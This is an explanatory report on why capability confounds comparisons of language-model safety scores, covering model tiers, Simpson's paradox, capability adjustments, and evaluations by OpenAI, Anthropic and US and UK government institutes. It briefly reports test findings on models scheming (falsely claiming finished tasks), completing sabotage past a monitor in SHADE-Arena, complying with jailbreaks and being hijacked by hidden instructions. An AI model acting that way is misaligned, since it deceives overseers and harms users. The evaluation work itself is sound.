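# Fixing the Model Tier When Comparing Safety Scores of Language Models

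## What a model tier is and what a safety comparison can claim

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions, writes code and increasingly operates other software on a user's behalf. Companies that develop these models usually sell a range, from small, cheap models for bulk work to large, expensive ones for difficult work. Developers, academic groups and government institutes test the models for harmful behaviour and publish scores, which readers use to rank the models and the companies behind them. These rankings can mislead when they compare models from different ends of the range, because a safety score often depends on how capable the tested model is. If one company's small model scores better than another company's largest, it may have been trained more carefully, or it may simply be less capable of causing harm.

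### How developers sell models in tiers

A *model tier* is a class of models of roughly equal capability, price or size that a tester chooses before seeing any safety scores. A group that the tester forms afterwards from the results is a *score band*. A developer's *flagship model* is its most capable general release, and its *compact model* is the smaller, cheaper release of the same generation. Most large developers also sell a model between the two.

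OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses four names. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company offers Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Terra comes third in price and performance and Luna last, in the order that StartupCafe's *OpenAI a prezentat modelul de inteligență artificială GPT-6.1 Terra* gives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has Fable at the top, then Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements: Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called Carbon the company's strongest model, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, presented Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks. Neon sits between those two, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*. At the end of November 2026 the main models and their prices,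 in US dollars per million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), were these:

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | November | $2 / $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | October | $1 / $5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | September | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8 / $40 |
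| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September | about $4 / $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | $0.10 / $0.50 for prompts under 100,000 tokens |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $2 / $10, doubling on 1 December |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | November | $3 / $15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | $1.50 / $7.50 |

Most of these prices come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own pages. Terra's comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), and Luna's comes from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The Opus 5.5 price is inferred from OpenAI's statement that Terra costs one-fourth as much per token.

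Model tiers do not match consistently across companies. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same, and so do Haiku 5.5 and Luna, but Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model costs fifteen times as much as either of the last two. Even within one company, a higher tier does not always mean a higher price or a better score. During November, Google's flagship, Carbon, cost less than its middle model, Neon. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) reports that Neon also scored 61 to Carbon's 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a *capability index* that combines each model's results on many capability benchmarks into one number. A model's settings can also change its results. On OpenAI's own collection of error-inducing prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra's error rate was 16.7 per cent at low reasoning effort and 4.3 per cent at maximum effort. Anyone who wants to compare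 similar models therefore has to decide what makes two models peers, and matching them by price, size or measured capability can produce different pairs.

A *within-tier comparison* compares models of the same tier, and a *cross-tier comparison* compares models of different tiers. Developers make both kinds. In May 2026, Anthropic made a cross-tier comparison when it reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from a class above Opus, on measures of whether a system acts in line with its users' interests and instructions (Help Net Security, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.8, prepares Mythos-class models for all customers*, 2026).

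### What a safety score measures

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 test cases, each with a request or an opportunity to do something harmful, and the model carries out the harmful act in 18 of them. The *harmful-action rate* is the share of test cases in which it does so, here 9 per cent. A *safety score* is any number from a test of harmful or unwanted behaviour, expressed here so that higher is safer. The simplest is 100 per cent minus the harmful-action rate, which gives this model a score of 91 per cent.

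Most published scores are about this simple. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases reused across models) and found that 166 of them, or 79 per cent, rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of cases that a model passes or fails. They prefer to call this figure an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, because it describes only how a model responded to particular prompts. Benchmarks typically report it without a margin of error, which matters when scores are close. With 18 failures in 200 cases, chance alone gives a margin of roughly four percentage points either way. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, so in the rest a mildly offensive reply and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure.

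### Unable or unwilling

*Capability* is what a model can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model may have a low harmful-action rate because it is unable to take harmful actions or because it tends not to take them. Yu and colleagues give an extreme example. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, outperforms the much older GPT-2 by any ordinary measure, yet one may judge it less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. GPT-2 looks safer in this comparison only because it is less capable.

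The difficulty is easier to see if one splits the harmful-action rate in two:

harmful-action rate = (share of cases in which the model attempts the act) × (share of those attempts that succeed)

An imaginary model A attempts the harmful act in 10 per cent of cases and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. Another imaginary model, B, attempts it in 60 per cent of cases and succeeds in 15 per cent of its attempts. Both have a harmful-action rate of 9 per cent and a safety score of 91 per cent, so a reader who has only the score cannot work out how often either model attempts the act or how often its attempts succeed. If the developer of model B releases a successor that attempts the act as often as B and succeeds as often as A, its harmful-action rate will be 54 per cent.

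Telling the two models apart requires a second measurement. The tester can read the transcripts and count attempts as well as successes, or add a *benign control*, a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one. A model that completes only the harmless task could probably have done both. Even then, the tester can mistake inability for restraint, because a model that fails to understand a request will not attempt it either.

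Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction between alignment and safety in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. They call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, though it may still fail because its capabilities are limited. They call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, which also depends on how people deploy it. Alignment in this sense is close to propensity. Safety is broader and also depends on capability, because a more capable model makes fewer blunders but can do more damage.

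The safeguards around a model can also affect its safety score. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic restricts Mythos to organisations that pass a verification programme. The two products could score very differently on a test made up of hacking requests, even if their underlying capability is the same. A safety score therefore applies to a product in a particular configuration, and the same name or price does not guarantee the same configuration.

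### Capability as a confounder

A *confounder* is a factor that affects both which things one compares and what they score, and so distorts the comparison. Suppose a university hospital and a district hospital each admit 1,000 patients. The university hospital admits 900 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, while the district hospital admits 100 severely ill patients and 900 mildly ill ones. At the university hospital, 10 per cent of the severe cases and 1 per cent of the mild ones die, which makes 91 deaths. At the district hospital the rates are 15 per cent and 2 per cent, which makes 33 deaths. On the raw figures the district hospital looks nearly three times as safe, although both kinds of patient do better at the university hospital. The raw figures mislead because severity affects both which hospital patients go to and whether they die.

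Capability can confound a safety ranking of models. When a ranking compares one company's compact model with another's flagship, the models differ in capability, which itself raises or lowers the score depending on the test. Readers may then credit a developer's training for a difference in scores that comes from the size of the model.

The parallel with hospitals is limited because patients are already ill when they arrive, whereas a model's capability comes from the same training that shapes its behaviour. A patient who chooses the university hospital does not take on the illnesses of its other patients, but a company that deploys a flagship model does get the flagship's capability. Whether a comparison should remove the effect of capability or include it therefore depends on what one wants to know.

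### Attribution, selection and trend

*Attribution* is the question of which developer trains models more safely, which a journalist or regulator wants to know when ranking companies. Verdict's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.6 for long-context workloads* reports Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 had an overall safety profile as good as, or better than, other frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day. Taken literally, the statement compares products. To draw a conclusion about how well Anthropic trains its models, one has to rule out other explanations for the result, and capability is an obvious one.

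*Selection* is the question of which model to deploy. A firm that wants software to read its invoices may be choosing between a flagship and a compact model, so its comparison crosses tiers. The chosen model's behaviour matters to the firm whatever its cause. The firm needs an estimate of harm in its own use, and a benchmark score is a rough guide to that. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older compact model, which refused 97.8 per cent of requests in a test of self-harm content and 84.8 per cent in a test of sexual content, a sevenfold difference in failures. In the real conversations they used, 0.05 per cent of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93 per cent concerned sexual content. Multiplying gives about one unrefused request in 90,000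 queries for self-harm and about one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) Two firms with different users could therefore read the same scores and reasonably choose different models.

*Trend* is the question of whether models are getting safer. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within the scope of its task and to be honest about what it could not do. That comparison holds the product name fixed, but not capability. The newer Terra solves 50.3 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while the older one solves 21.5 per cent. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that it is level with GPT-6 Astra, a flagship released in September, on one benchmark of professional tasks. It also meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of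 two danger levels, which OpenAI had first assigned to Astra about eight weeks earlier. If OpenAI's account is right, the product became both better behaved and more dangerous if misused. The safety trend for a product line can therefore differ from the trend for models of a given capability.

The same result can help answer one of these questions but not another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, a suite of thousands of simulated scenarios. It also says that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1, from the tier above, on most work. This is useful to a customer choosing between Claude models, and it is some evidence of a trend at Anthropic. It is of little help with attribution, because Anthropic describes the audit as a test of Claude, and ranking developers would require including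 other developers' models.

Testers can take one of three views on comparing the safety scores of models with unequal capability. The within-tier view is that scores are comparable only between models of the same tier, such as two flagships or two compact models. The adjustment view is that testers may compare models of any tier if they apply a *capability adjustment*, a statistical estimate of how the models would compare if their measured capability were equal. The cross-tier view is that raw scores from different tiers should be compared directly, because capability is part of what makes a model safe or dangerous in use.

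## The case for comparing only models of the same tier

A tester who wants to judge whether one company trains its models more safely than another can test only the finished models, and each model's score depends on both its training and its capability. The argument for staying within a tier is that testers cannot separate these two effects from a single cross-tier comparison, but they can choose models of similar capability at the start.

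### Splitting a score gap in two

Suppose a tester compares the compact model of developer X with the flagship of developer Y and finds that X's model has a harmful-action rate 7 points higher. That gap is the sum of two parts:

X compact − Y flagship = (X flagship − Y flagship) + (X compact − X flagship)

The first bracket is the gap at equal capability, which is the quantity needed to answer a question about attribution. The second is the change in X's own rate between its flagship and its compact model, which is the part due to the capability difference. The tester has measured only the left-hand side. The 7 points could come entirely from training or entirely from capability. The first bracket could also be −1 and the second 8, in which case X is the safer developer. Running more test cases makes the 7 more precise but doesn't show how it splits between the two brackets.

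Higher capability can improve or worsen a safety score, depending on the test. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, found lower median harmful-action rates in expensive models than in cheap ones, with exceptions at both ends of the price range. GPT-2, as the previous section explained, looks safe because it can do so little. If higher capability always improved the score, a compact model's win over a flagship would still be informative, because the compact model would have won despite a handicap. But a tester who does not know how capability affects the score on a particular test cannot say which developer a cross-tier comparison favours.

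When both models come from the same tier, capability contributes almost nothing to the difference between their scores, whether higher capability raises or lowers them. The main attraction of same-tier comparison is that the tester does not need to know how capability affects the score, which a statistical adjustment would have to estimate. The two models only need to be about equally capable.

### How a mixed roster reverses a ranking

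Averaging over several models does not remove the problem and can make it worse. Suppose the harmful-action rates of two developers are as follows, and that all of a developer's models in one tier have the same rate:

| Developer | Flagship models | Compact models |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 10% |
| Y | 3% | 12% |

X is safer in both tiers. Suppose the *roster*, the exact list of model versions and settings that the tester uses, has five models from each developer. It includes one flagship and four compact models from X, so X's average is (2 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5 = 8.4 per cent. It includes four flagships and one compact model from Y, so Y's average is (4 × 3 + 12) ÷ 5 = 4.8 per cent, which makes Y look much safer than X.

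Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The hospitals in the previous section were another example. The individual measurements are sound, but the averages mislead because X's covers mostly compact models and Y's mostly flagships. If both rosters had the same mix, X would have the better average whatever the mix was. With equal numbers of each, X would average 6 per cent and Y 7.5 per cent.

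The imbalance need not be extreme. If X's roster stays the same, Y ties X when two of Y's five models are flagships and beats it when three are. A tester can easily produce such a roster by accident, for instance by including whichever models the testing software supports, and a company that chooses which of its models to submit could do it on purpose.

The table also lets us break down the 7-point gap above, between the 10 per cent rate of X's compact model and the 3 per cent rate of Y's flagship. The gap between developers at equal capability accounts for −1 point, and the difference in capability accounts for 8. Using Y's compact model for the split instead of X's flagship gives −2 and 9. The two results differ because X's lead is larger among compact models, so even a complete set of measurements may not yield one number for how much safer a developer is, though it does yield the right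 order.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published their results on the same day, OpenAI's in OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic's in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). Both reports covered the same six models. Anthropic's were Claude Opus 4, its flagship, and Claude Sonnet 4, from the tier below. OpenAI's were the reasoning models o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly.

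This roster contains no well-matched pair of flagships. Bowman and colleagues left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with their testing tools. The nearest match for Opus 4 is probably o3, but GPT-4.1 is also a candidate because Bowman and colleagues describe both it and Opus 4 as higher-end general-purpose models. The two companies also used different settings, with OpenAI usually testing the Claude models with reasoning on and Anthropic running its main behavioural tests with it off.

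Both companies warned against exact comparisons. OpenAI cited unequal access and its greater familiarity with its own models, and Bowman and colleagues added that the flagship model was missing. Both companies still drew conclusions about which models did better, but only some of those conclusions hold when comparing models of the same tier.

OpenAI reported almost no difference in scheming between its own models and Anthropic's, but differences appear when models of the same tier are compared. OpenAI ran each of 13 simulated environments 100 times, tempting models to break a promise, for example, or to claim falsely that they had finished a task. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse. OpenAI therefore did better between the larger models, o3 and Opus 4, and Anthropic did better between the smaller ones, o4-mini and Sonnet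 4. Averaging by developer hides both differences because they go in opposite directions. The comparison between the smaller models may also be unfair to o4-mini, because the designers developed almost all of the scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, looking for cases in which those models misbehaved.

Opus 4 does better on misuse than its OpenAI peer if that peer is GPT-4.1, and worse if it is o3. Bowman and colleagues had an AI agent hold more than a thousand long conversations with each model, some of them asking for help with crimes such as making drugs or bombs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than Opus 4 did, while o3 was more cautious than Opus 4 and about level with Sonnet 4. Comparing within a tier therefore supports claims about these pairs of models, but not a general claim that either company's models are harder to misuse. The result for o3 is also fragile,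 since o3 showed no advantage over the Claude models when a different AI agent did the testing.

The finding on factual questions is more robust. When OpenAI asked for facts about real people without letting the models search the web, the Claude models declined to answer almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini, which made more errors. The gap separates both Claude models from both OpenAI models, so a mismatch of tiers is unlikely to explain it. It seems to reflect a difference in how the two companies trained their reasoning models.

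Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried to separate the effect of capability from other factors in one test, SHADE-Arena. The test gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and a second model monitors it for signs of sabotage. The Claude models completed the sabotage far more often than OpenAI's, so they look much more dangerous on the raw figures. The researchers used success on the main task as a control and concluded that most of the gap came from differences in effective capability. After adjusting for this, they found that o3 was less effective at sabotage than they expected and o4-mini was more effective.

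This supports the within-tier view but also exposes a weakness in it, since two models of the same tier can still be unequal in a particular test. Part of the capability difference came from Anthropic's software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and so probably handicapped o3 and o4-mini. Pairing o3 with Opus 4 would not have removed that handicap. OpenAI found a smaller example when it translated harmful requests into Guarani and other languages with little training data. The Claude models sometimes resisted, apparently because they did not understand the request.

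### Twenty models in one ranking

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, ranked 20 models from ten developers in what he calls the Aymara matrix. He works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. The test had 25 prompts for each of ten policies, on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. The same proprietary AI model wrote the prompts and graded the answers, and Contreras discarded 24 prompts that the software graded inconsistently. A human who checked 226 of the grades agreed with 93 per cent of them.

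The study compares models from different tiers. OpenAI has three models, from GPT-4.1 down to GPT-4.1 Nano, while xAI and DeepSeek have one each. Anthropic has Sonnet 4 and the older, compact Claude Haiku 3.5, but no flagship. Contreras lists five limitations of the study but does not include the mix of model sizes. Haiku 3.5 came first with a safety score of 86.2 per cent, and Cohere's Command R came last with 52.4 per cent.

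The ranking is less certain than those figures suggest. Each model has only ten results, one per policy, and after correcting for the large number of comparisons between models, Contreras found no pair that differed significantly. He attributes this to the small sample, but his calculation also treats differences between the policies as noise, and those differences are very large. The average score was 96 per cent on misinformation and 24 per cent on privacy and impersonation. From the standard deviations he reports, two models would need to differ by about 40 points to pass his test, and the largest gap in the ranking is 34. All the models faced the same policies, so one can subtract the differences between policies first, which lowers the required gap to roughly 21 points. The top of the ranking then differs significantly from the bottom, but the first six models, which are within 3.1 points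 of one another, still cannot be separated.

A within-tier reading changes surprisingly little. These are the scores of the largest and smallest models tested from the five highest-ranked developers:

| Developer | Largest model tested | Score | Smallest model tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | GPT-4.1 Nano | 85.3% |
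| Amazon | Nova Premier | 85.6% | Nova Lite | 78.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | 69.7% | Mistral Small | 70.3% |

The order of developers is almost the same in both columns, so Contreras's claim that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google tend to score highest still holds, though Google's lead over Mistral is well within the margin of error. Haiku 3.5 leads Sonnet 4 by 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to support the claim that it is the safest of the 20 models.

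The scores also show little sign of a consistent capability effect. Of the eight developers with more than one model on the roster, four had a smallest model that scored higher than their largest, and four had one that scored lower. Capability, the confounder that comparing within a tier is meant to remove, therefore seems to have a weak effect on this test, and comparing across tiers would probably have led to the same conclusions about developers.

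### The US government's evaluations of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has compared several Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons matter more than a vendor's ranking because officials may use them to decide which models are safe for public bodies and companies to adopt.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation covered three DeepSeek models. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, it compared them with GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an *open-weight* model from OpenAI, meaning that anyone can download and run it. One test used *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious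 requests in this test, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

The American models were not all in the same tier as DeepSeek's. In a later table of results, CAISI put GPT-5 at 73.5 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 35.5 per cent. The closest match was gpt-oss, which scored higher than R1-0528 on hacking, slightly lower on software engineering and lower on science. A within-tier comparison would compare only those two, whereas the 8 per cent figure pools the American models. If that figure is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 per cent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. That would still leave a gap of 62 points, so the claim that DeepSeek's model was much easier to jailbreak probably holds.

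CAISI has since applied something close to a within-tier rule, but to prices. To judge whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was good value, CAISI (2026) excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On CAISI's capability index, V4 Pro scores 800, GPT-5.4 mini scores 749, and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro corresponds to more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's flagship was thus a peer of OpenAI's compact model, and comparing it with OpenAI's flagship would have been little help in judging value for money. The same reasoning applies to safety, but this evaluation reported no safety scores.

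CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Beijing company's model level with GPT-5.2 in overall capability and with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. For the safety tests, CAISI compared it with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but not with GPT-5.2. The newer models in that group are more capable than GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building a working attack on a web browser's software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent.

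CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models it tested. This finding describes the products but is weak evidence about how the models were trained. CAISI ran the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, including any separate programs the developer had set up to block dangerous topics. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers, and it cautions that tests through the developer's own service might give different results. Matching the models by capability would not remove this difference in safeguards.

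The comparison with other Chinese models is better controlled. GLM-5.2 resisted *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads, for longer than other open-weight models. These included DeepSeek V4, which CAISI also ran on its own servers. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 perform similarly on most capability tests. For example, on PortBench, a software-engineering test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 43.8 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent. The hijacking comparison is therefore close to a within-tier one, and it is more informative about GLM-5.2 itself than CAISI's other safety findings on the model.

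The most recent published evaluation compares models' capabilities, not their safety. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two government institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Their only safety finding is that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, which is true regardless of the model's tier. A newer comparison may not appear soon, because CAISI, which now has a different name, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

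### Fewer models and less data

The main drawback of the within-tier view is that it discards most of the possible comparisons. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but if a tester sorts them into three tiers of seven, seven and six, only 57 of those pairs remain. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic had eight pairs with one model from each company, and a strict reading of the within-tier rule leaves one or two. The rule also doesn't help a firm choosing between a flagship and a compact model, because it rules out that comparison.

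With so few models in each tier, a developer's reputation can depend on a single one. If o3 happens to be unusually cautious for an OpenAI model, readers who compare it with Opus 4 will attribute that caution to the whole company. Testing o3 on more prompts would measure its caution more precisely, but checking whether it is typical would require testing more OpenAI models of similar capability, and a company rarely sells several of those at once.

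Many models have no published safety scores. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. The firm found safety results it could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, an average of three to four per company from 2021 to September 2026. Dividing those 31 by tier and generation would leave many groups with one model or none.

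Comparing only models of the same tier also discards the pairs that show how much capability affects the score. In the Aymara matrix, comparing each developer's largest model with its smallest suggested that size made little consistent difference. A tester who kept to one tier would not have made that comparison or learned that the restriction was probably unnecessary on this test.

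## The case for adjusting scores for capability instead

Adjusting for capability lets testers use the cross-tier pairs that the within-tier rule discards. If a tester can estimate how much the harmful-action rate changes with each extra point of capability, they can subtract the effect of capability from the gap between any two models. The rest of the gap must come from something else, such as how the developers trained the models.

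### A tier is a crude bracket

Tiers impose cutoffs on capability, which varies continuously. Suppose a tester puts models that score 130 to 139 on a capability index in one tier and models that score 140 to 149 in the next. The within-tier rule forbids comparing models at 139 and 140, which are nearly equal, but allows comparing models at 140 and 149. Real tiers have the same fault, since Google's Neon slightly outscores Carbon, the model one tier above it.

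*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts 23 models into four capability groups to see whether the causes of unsanctioned behaviour change as models improve. It places models that lack a direct capability measurement by their release date and the capability of the developer's other models. The grouping puts the compact Claude Haiku 4.5 with the older flagship Claude Opus 4, and separates Opus 4 from its close successor, Opus 4.1. As a check, the paper also includes an analysis with a continuous capability index.

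Medical statisticians face this choice whenever they sort patients into groups by weight or blood pressure. Grouping avoids strong assumptions about the shape of a relationship, as *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* acknowledges. But it also loses information, and results can change with the choice of cut-points, as *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out. Grouping a confounder also raises the risk of a false positive, according to *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*, because differences inside each group remain. For example, if the harmful-action rate rises by half a point per point of capability, two models in the same tier with capability scores of 140 and 149 will differ by 4.5 points even if their developers trained them equally well.

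### Regression on a capability index

*Regression* fits a line through the results of many models. The tester plots each model's harmful-action rate against its capability, finds the line that comes closest to all the points, and reads off its slope, which is the change in the rate for each extra point of capability. Then:

gap at equal capability = observed gap − slope × difference in capability

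Suppose model M has a harmful-action rate of 9 per cent and model N has one of 3 per cent, and M scores 10 points higher on the index. For scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates with an item response model, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. With a slope of 0.5, capability accounts for 5 of the 6 points between M and N and leaves a gap of 1. But the slope is only an estimate. If it may lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the answer changes a great deal:

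| Slope | Part of the gap due to capability | Gap at equal capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 1 point |
| 0.8 | 8 points | −2 points |

At the low end N's developer looks clearly better, and at the high end M's does. The order flips at a slope of 0.6, which is the observed gap divided by the difference in capability. A tester who can't estimate the slope precisely can still publish this break-even value and let readers judge whether a slope that steep is plausible. Chance adds further uncertainty, since with 200 test cases per model, the observed gap of 6 points has a margin of error of nearly 5.

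A straight line can also predict impossible values when rates are low. With a slope of 0.8, a model 15 points less capable than M would have a predicted harmful-action rate of −3 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend working with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 50 to 54 per cent are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by less than 1.2. *Logistic regression* fits the line to the logarithm of the odds, so it never predicts a rate below zero.

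A bigger problem is that the slope can partly reflect differences between developers. If the most careful developer also sells the most capable models, a line fitted to all the models will make the effect of care look like an effect of capability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, accuracy on general questions and the success rate of attacks had a correlation of −0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. After subtracting each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Almost all of the apparent effect of capability came from differences between models and between languages, which may have causes other than capability.

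The usual remedy gives each developer its own starting level and estimates the slope only from differences between models from the same developer. This assumes all developers share one slope, which may be false. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. The differences in avoiding harm are small and may be noise, but if they are real, a shared slope will be wrong for at least one of the two companies.

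### Matching on nearest capability

*Matching* needs no slope. Before looking at any safety scores, the tester sets a maximum distance in capability, called a *caliper*. They pair each of one developer's models with the other developer's model closest in capability, drop any model without a partner within the caliper, and average the differences in harmful-action rate. This resembles a within-tier comparison, but each pair has its own bracket, so no fixed boundary separates models of similar capability.

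A narrower caliper removes more of the distortion. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* reports a classic result by Cochran and Rubin for a single continuous confounder with a linear effect. A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99 per cent of the bias, while one of a full standard deviation removed 74 per cent. If capability has a standard deviation of 10 index points across the roster, those calipers are 2 and 10 points wide. With few models, however, a 2-point caliper may leave hardly any pairs.

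The order of pairing can also change the result. Suppose developer X has models at 145 and 149, developer Y has models at 147 and 155, and the caliper is 6 points. If the tester starts with X's weaker model, they pair it with Y's model at 147 and then pair X's stronger model with the one at 155. If they start with X's stronger model, they pair it with the one at 147, and X's weaker model has no match within the caliper. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* warns that random ordering lets an analyst try several orders and keep a convenient one, so the tester should fix the order in advance too.

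Even models that are almost equally capable can behave very differently. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 14 models worked out which of 15 possible tasks a simulated user meant by a vague request. This is closer to a test of helpfulness than of safety, but capability can confound it in the same way. On the shopping tasks, every model scored between 81 and 88 per cent when the request was clear, but when it was vague, their scores for identifying the right task ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability at the task itself can explain little of that spread.

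### Partial rank correlation

Regression and matching estimate the gap between particular models or developers. *Partial rank correlation* measures whether two quantities are related across many models once capability is held fixed. For example, two safety tests may agree because both detect careful training, or only because both scores rise with capability.

The tester first ranks the models on each test and on capability, giving tied models the average of the ranks they share. The tester then regresses each test's ranks on the capability ranks to predict each model's rank on that test. The *residual* is the actual rank minus the predicted one, so a positive residual means a model did better than expected for its capability. Finally, the tester correlates the two sets of residuals.

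Here is an invented example with five models, where 5 is the most capable or the safest. On both tests, the regression predicts a rank of 3 plus 0.8 times the distance of the model's capability rank from 3:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | Residual, test 1 | Residual, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1.0 |
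| S | 4 | 5 | 5 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Most of the agreement between the two tests came from capability, since the correlation is 0.7 between their ranks but only 0.17 between the residuals. Papers differ on the last step. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, correlates the residuals directly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, ranks the residuals before correlating them, which would give 0.3 here.

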